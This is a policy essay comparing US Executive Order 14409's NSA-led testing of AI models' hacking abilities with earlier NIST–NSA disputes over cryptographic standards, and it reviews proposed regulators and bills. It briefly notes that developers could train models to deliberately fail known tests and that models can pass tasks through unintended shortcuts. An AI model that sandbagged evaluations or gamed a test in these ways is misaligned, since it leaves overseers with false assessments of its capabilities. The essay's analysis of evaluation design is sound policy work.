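Commentators on Executive Order 14409 have mostly looked for precedents outside the history of NIST and the NSA. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compared the new process with export controls on encryption. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an article in Tech Policy Press, compared it with drug approvals, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits. The Computer Security Act of 1987 and the 1989 memorandum are closer precedents in one way, because they divided work between the same two agencies. De Mooy does not make that comparison, so the case for it rests on the wording of the documents.

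| | Act of 1987 | 1989 memorandum, clause III.7 | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security standards for civilian federal computers | Security techniques to be developed for those computers | Hacking abilities of commercial AI models |
| Who decides | NIST writes a standard and the Secretary of Commerce issues it | NIST and the NSA must agree | Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the tests; the NSA's director makes the "determination" |
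| Whom they consult | The NSA | Each other | On the tests, NIST and two White House officials; on the determination, the same two officials, CISA and the Defense Department |
| What they publish | The standard, and any presidential veto | Nothing until the joint review is over | Nothing required; they share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| What happens in a disagreement | The secretary's decision stands unless the president personally overrules it | Work stops; after 60 days either agency may appeal to two secretaries, and then the dispute may go to the president | No procedure |
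| Who tells Congress | The administration, after a veto; an advisory board also reports | Nobody | Nobody |

Under the order, the NSA decides and NIST advises, which roughly reverses their roles in the Act. A draft that the president rejected in May left the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, off the list of agencies to consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

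But unlike the 1989 memorandum, the order does not take away anything Congress gave NIST. Its critics therefore have to argue that NSA leadership is unwise, not that it defies Congress.

The lack of a procedure for resolving disagreements also has a different effect now than it had under the 1989 memorandum. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the 30 days run out while the government and the developer still disagree. Formally, the developer can release the model, whereas an unresolved disagreement under the memorandum stopped NIST's project indefinitely.

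Congress is worse off in one respect than it was in 1989, when its auditors could read the memorandum and criticize it clause by clause at a public hearing. The administration has kept the framework for early access to models secret, so outsiders cannot do the same with it.

### Writing a standard and measuring a product

In cryptography, the nearest equivalent to testing an AI model is validating a finished product under FIPS 140, rather than writing a standard for engineers to follow. But a FIPS 140 laboratory knows the correct output for each key and message. A tester assessing a model's hacking ability has only its scores on selected tasks, which also depend on the tools, time and money the tester allows.

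Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, said in the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that any new AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time," while the thing it measured kept changing. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that the existing tests were already too easy for the newest models. Once every model solves nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer show which models are more dangerous.

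This difference limits how far lessons from the disputed standards apply to AI. The NSA cannot hide a trapdoor in a model by measuring it, and a mistaken score matters less once a newer model has replaced the one tested. But a 30-day review leaves outsiders no time to correct a mistake before a release, although they could still improve the next test.

The threshold for a covered frontier model is more like a cryptographic standard than the tests are, because it is a general rule that applies to every developer and could stay in place while testers replace the test questions. The arguments for publishing a cryptographic standard therefore apply better to the threshold than to the questions.

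### Can an agency that exploits weaknesses be trusted to report them?

The NSA almost certainly gave NIST a random number generator with a trapdoor, so people have reason to worry about what the NSA will do with the flaws that AI models find. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) raise a related concern, though they don't refer to cryptography. They expect governments to fall back on intelligence agencies when civilian agencies can't respond to a new danger. They write that intelligence agencies have "a bias toward secrecy and centralized control," struggle to adapt to commercial technology and have traditionally had little to do with domestic regulation.

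The NSA's supporters answer, with good reason, that people who attack networks know what defenders need to fix. The designers of DES could protect it against differential cryptanalysis only because they knew about the attack. The NSA also has to protect American military networks, and underestimating a model's danger would leave those networks exposed to anyone who used the model to attack them.

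Several experts at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy research organization, saw advantages in the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). Tess deBlanc-Knowles wrote that it would spare developers from inventing their own process for risky releases, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, and would let the government strengthen its own systems before a model came out. Kit Conklin thought voluntary, classified tests that protected companies' secrets were far better than a broad licensing requirement. Ferren, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the order a good start but wanted a more robust policy.

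Secrecy also has a practical justification. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that any organization with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for foreign spies. The NSA has long guarded such material, although the Snowden leak showed that it can fail. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argued on the podcast that a regulator designed without a place for national security would not survive its first crisis.

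Jen Roberts, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, expected the NSA's tests to give the government "a significant intelligence advantage" over time, because it would know the most that each model could do in an attack before the public had the model. Roberts counted this as a benefit, which it is for American intelligence, but it worries critics because knowledge of a flaw is useful for spying only until somebody repairs it.

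The comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG is therefore only partly right. The NSA could gain from a weak generator that nobody else could predict, but it would gain little from a test that gave dangerous models low scores. The conflict of interest lies mainly in what the NSA does with the flaws that testing finds. Moving the tests to another agency would help only if the NSA did not receive the results. A more direct remedy would be to require that every flaw be sent by a deadline to the clearinghouse that the order created for repairs, and that exceptions be recorded.

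### Does a civilian agency need its own experts?

NIST had the legal power to reject Dual_EC_DRBG but relied on the NSA's judgment. If NIST can't check a classified score, being consulted about it is worth little, and even the right to make the decision might not help much. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

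Lieutenant General Odom objected that a second program at NIST would duplicate the NSA's. His objection is stronger today in one respect, because AI companies compete with the government for the same few qualified people. Nguyen said that the companies complain about a lack of competent outside auditors after hiring the competent ones themselves. If CAISI and the NSA both recruit from the people who remain, each may end up with too few.

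But the NSA does not have the lead in AI that it once had in cryptography. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call CAISI the government's deepest repository of AI expertise. Testing a model's hacking skills requires knowing how real attacks work and how to get a model to perform at its best. The NSA is probably stronger in the first and CAISI in the second, so a joint team, like the one that worked on the tests of OpenAI's o1, would duplicate less work than Odom's argument suggests.

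The order names Treasury, CISA and the NSA as equals in building the tests, but Treasury and CISA, like NIST, may have to defer to the NSA on technical questions. The Brennan Center found that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that Treasury lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. The NSA had avoided steep cuts, though it had lost some of its leaders in a political purge.

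A civilian agency could also check the NSA's work without repeating all of it, as NIST's advisers recognized in 2014. CAISI could repeat a sample of the classified tests, or have cleared university researchers do so. Such checks would cost more than in cryptography, where anyone with a copy of the standard can look for flaws, because an AI tester needs access to the model and enough computing power to run it.

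### Would publishing the tests do more harm than good?

Outsiders found the flaws in Clipper, Dual_EC_DRBG and the first signature standard because they had the published designs or, in Matt Blaze's case, a sample chip. They have no such access to the classified AI tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that nobody will be able to comment on the criteria, although federal standards are usually open to comment. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council said that hospitals and utilities will have to act on assessments they can't verify.

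The best reply is that a developer can train a model on a published test, whereas a cipher doesn't change when people read its design. Tabassi warned that a benchmark becomes a training target as soon as a company needs to pass it, and that training a model to pass costs much less than making it safe. The order could also create the opposite temptation, because a high score brings government attention. A developer that wanted to avoid that attention could train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

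Publishing a task could also help attackers by revealing a real flaw that nobody has repaired. Even harmless tasks can mislead testers when a model finds a shortcut. For example, if a model is supposed to break into a server to find a password, but the testers have left the password in a log file, the model can pass by reading the file instead. NIST has published advice for other testers on this kind of cheating, which shows that an agency can be open about its methods without releasing the answers.

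Cryptographers solve a similar problem by publishing the algorithm and keeping the key secret. For AI, the government could publish the kinds of task, the scoring method, the threshold and the margin of error, while keeping the individual tasks secret and replacing them often. De Mooy's comparison with export controls supports this approach. The old export rules specified which key lengths required a license, so a company could work out its obligations even though the government's assessment methods were classified.

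AI has no single number as convenient as a key length. Some laws and proposals set a threshold for the computing used to train a model, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer knows its model's total before training begins, but could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then improve the model with methods that add little to the total. De Mooy accepts that such a threshold can only be a first screen.

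An article in Just Security argued that judging whether a model can find and exploit a given software flaw is relatively objective, much more so than judging whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. If so, this supports the order's narrow scope, but it also weakens the case for a secret threshold. The government could announce, for example, that it will cover any model that takes over a well-maintained office network without human help in at least three of ten attempts. That would give developers a rough idea of whether their models would be covered, without telling attackers anything about the network in the test.

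### Can two agencies make different decisions about the same model?

NIST lets civilian agencies use the P-256 elliptic curve, while the NSA keeps it off its list for national security systems. Neither agency has to persuade the other, and a manufacturer can support both lists. But only one decision is possible about whether the public can use an AI model.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone. Rasser reports that the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and that one customer, a legal technology company, sued because it thought the government had no authority to issue the directive.

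As written, the order is voluntary and covers only hacking, and its supporters can reply that it did not cause the shutdown. But companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration had given it the "green light." Nguyen also said that many in the industry would call the tests mandatory.

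The shutdown also shows the limits of the cryptographic precedent. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, issued the directive under export control law. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. A better division of testing between NIST and the NSA would not by itself have prevented the shutdown, because the power to restrict a model belonged to other officials. Rasser therefore separates the question of who evaluates models from that of who may act on the results, and wants Congress to settle both.

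The two agencies could still keep separate lists of models for the government's own use. The NSA could choose the models that may run on national security systems, and NIST could advise civilian agencies on theirs. The government also has options between allowing and blocking a public release. Rasser suggests requiring a repair and monitoring for a narrow problem, limiting access for a moderate one, and reserving emergency orders for acute threats. The two agencies still could not make opposite decisions about the same release, but these options would make a disagreement between them less damaging.

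### Independent assessors and published criteria for partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The objection assumes that the director has both powers, but the order leaves that unclear. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. Government officials would still make the final decision.

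The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. NIST's program for validating cryptographic products works much the same way. The research centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money.

The assessors would be much less independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and those relationships would help the work start quickly. But a center that needs the department's next contract has a reason not to embarrass the NSA. The proposal would probably be better at catching honest mistakes than at dealing with the conflict between the NSA's missions. Letting CAISI appoint some of the assessors would help.

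The federation's other proposal would take fewer resources and is easier to defend. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organizations had access and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A rural hospital that wanted to join could not find out what it needed to qualify. The Center for American Progress worried that an administration could secretly give early access to one political party's national committee and refuse it to the other's. Published criteria would make such favoritism harder to justify, though they wouldn't make it impossible.

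This second proposal has the same structure as the 1987 Act, because a civilian agency would write and publish the rule after taking the NSA's advice. The proposal would not require the government to reveal anything about its tests.

### Publishing CAISI's results again

Letting CAISI publish its evaluations again, as Senator Budd has asked, would make the public less dependent on what developers choose to disclose. It would also let researchers look for errors in CAISI's methods, as they could with its evaluation of DeepSeek's model.

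De Mooy proposes more modestly that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and that it promptly announce any restriction with a reason. These figures would show whether the government routinely exceeds 30 days or treats one company differently from the others. They would not show whether the tests were any good, so they would complement CAISI's reports rather than replace them.

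De Mooy also wants a developer to be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. A developer could appeal to another authority. Clause III.7 of the 1989 memorandum set the opposite default. De Mooy does not mention the memorandum, but its history supports the proposal. An agency that wants to block something should have to act by a deadline, because otherwise it can block it just by not acting.

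The main objection is that companies may share less with a tester that publishes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want officials to define these levels before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set its limits. A public rating could still hurt a company's sales, but the company could no longer argue that publication would reveal its trade secrets.

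### An industry-funded regulator

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

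Such a body could pay higher salaries than the government, which would help with the shortage of experts. It could also cover dangers that the order leaves out. Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute, because the companies would pay and the administration could avoid creating a licensing agency. But Fortune noted that critics have long accused FINRA of conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

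Nguyen and colleagues do not reject the idea but would divide the work. People without industry funding would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations, and RAND's experience with classified research could be combined with a civil liberties group's knowledge of rights. Companies would have to promise funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

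Under Nguyen and colleagues' plan for the intelligence agencies, a small group with security clearances would help the testers understand current threats, "without the government writing the tests." The NSA had a similar role in civilian cryptography under the 1987 Act, although Nguyen and colleagues do not make that comparison. Two of them held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST, which makes it a little more credible that both agencies could accept such an arrangement.

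This arrangement could fail if the people who write the AI tests receive only conclusions from the cleared group, as most of NIST's staff did with the signature algorithm. They would then have to choose between trusting the NSA and ignoring it. To avoid this, at least some of them would need clearances and the power to refuse advice that came without evidence.

An industry body might not keep its independence from the government either. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, Congress found gaps in stockbrokers' self-regulation and expanded federal control over it in 1975. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects that the Constitution is an obstacle to the whole proposal. The proposal would therefore probably need a statute and might still be challenged in court.

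### Bills that would write CAISI into law

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would go furthest toward restoring the 1987 arrangement. It would create a testing center within NIST to replace CAISI's informal status. The center would run classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, covering cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would have to consult members of the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, but its director would make the decisions.

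The bill would fill two of the gaps in the executive order. It would require the center to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, and the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress every year, including on the center's consultations with other agencies. If the Computer Security Act had required such a report, Congress could have asked about the working group's disputes without waiting for an advocacy group to sue for the records.

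But the bill does not repeal the order, so the NSA could keep its secret threshold for a covered frontier model while NIST published a separate definition of a covered frontier system. This would resemble the two lists of approved cryptography, except that both definitions could apply to the same product at once. DeBlanc-Knowles had already warned that the order created a parallel track that might confuse companies about which agency to work with. Congress could fix this by telling the NSA to use NIST's definition, or by limiting the NSA's threshold to models for national security systems.

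The bill would not guarantee publication either. The director "may" publish an evaluation, so the White House could still pressure the director not to. Information from a developer would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. Companies have good reason to want this protection, but lawsuits under that act revealed much of what the public knows about the NSA's part in the signature standard and in NIST's post-quantum work. A required summary of each evaluation, without trade secrets or methods of attack, would protect companies and still leave a record.

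The bill's other weakness is money. It authorizes $20 million a year, less than a quarter of the $84 million that the Institute for Progress, a research organization, thinks CAISI needs. The bill also lets the center hire no more than 15 technical experts under special pay rules. Roll Call (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove that limit. Congress made a similar mistake after 1987, when it gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer security but little money to carry it out.

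A broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. CAISI would also license private organizations to audit the largest developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Private auditors would ease the shortage of government experts, but each developer would have to retain its own. Unless someone else paid or chose the auditor, the draft would recreate the conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues saw in credit ratings. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), the draft would also block state AI laws for three years. That gives people an unrelated reason to oppose it.

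Rasser would build a stronger agency on CAISI's foundations, with fixed terms for its leaders, staff on loan from the NSA and regular audits by the Government Accountability Office. The agency would review models for 30 days before release and issue written findings. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a reported danger and could then order temporary restrictions, subject to court review. Rasser's proposal would address the June shutdown more directly than the House bill, which gives its center no enforcement power. It would also make review compulsory, which the administration promised not to do.

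Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also urged the administration in October to require federal safety standards and independent tests, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). But any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
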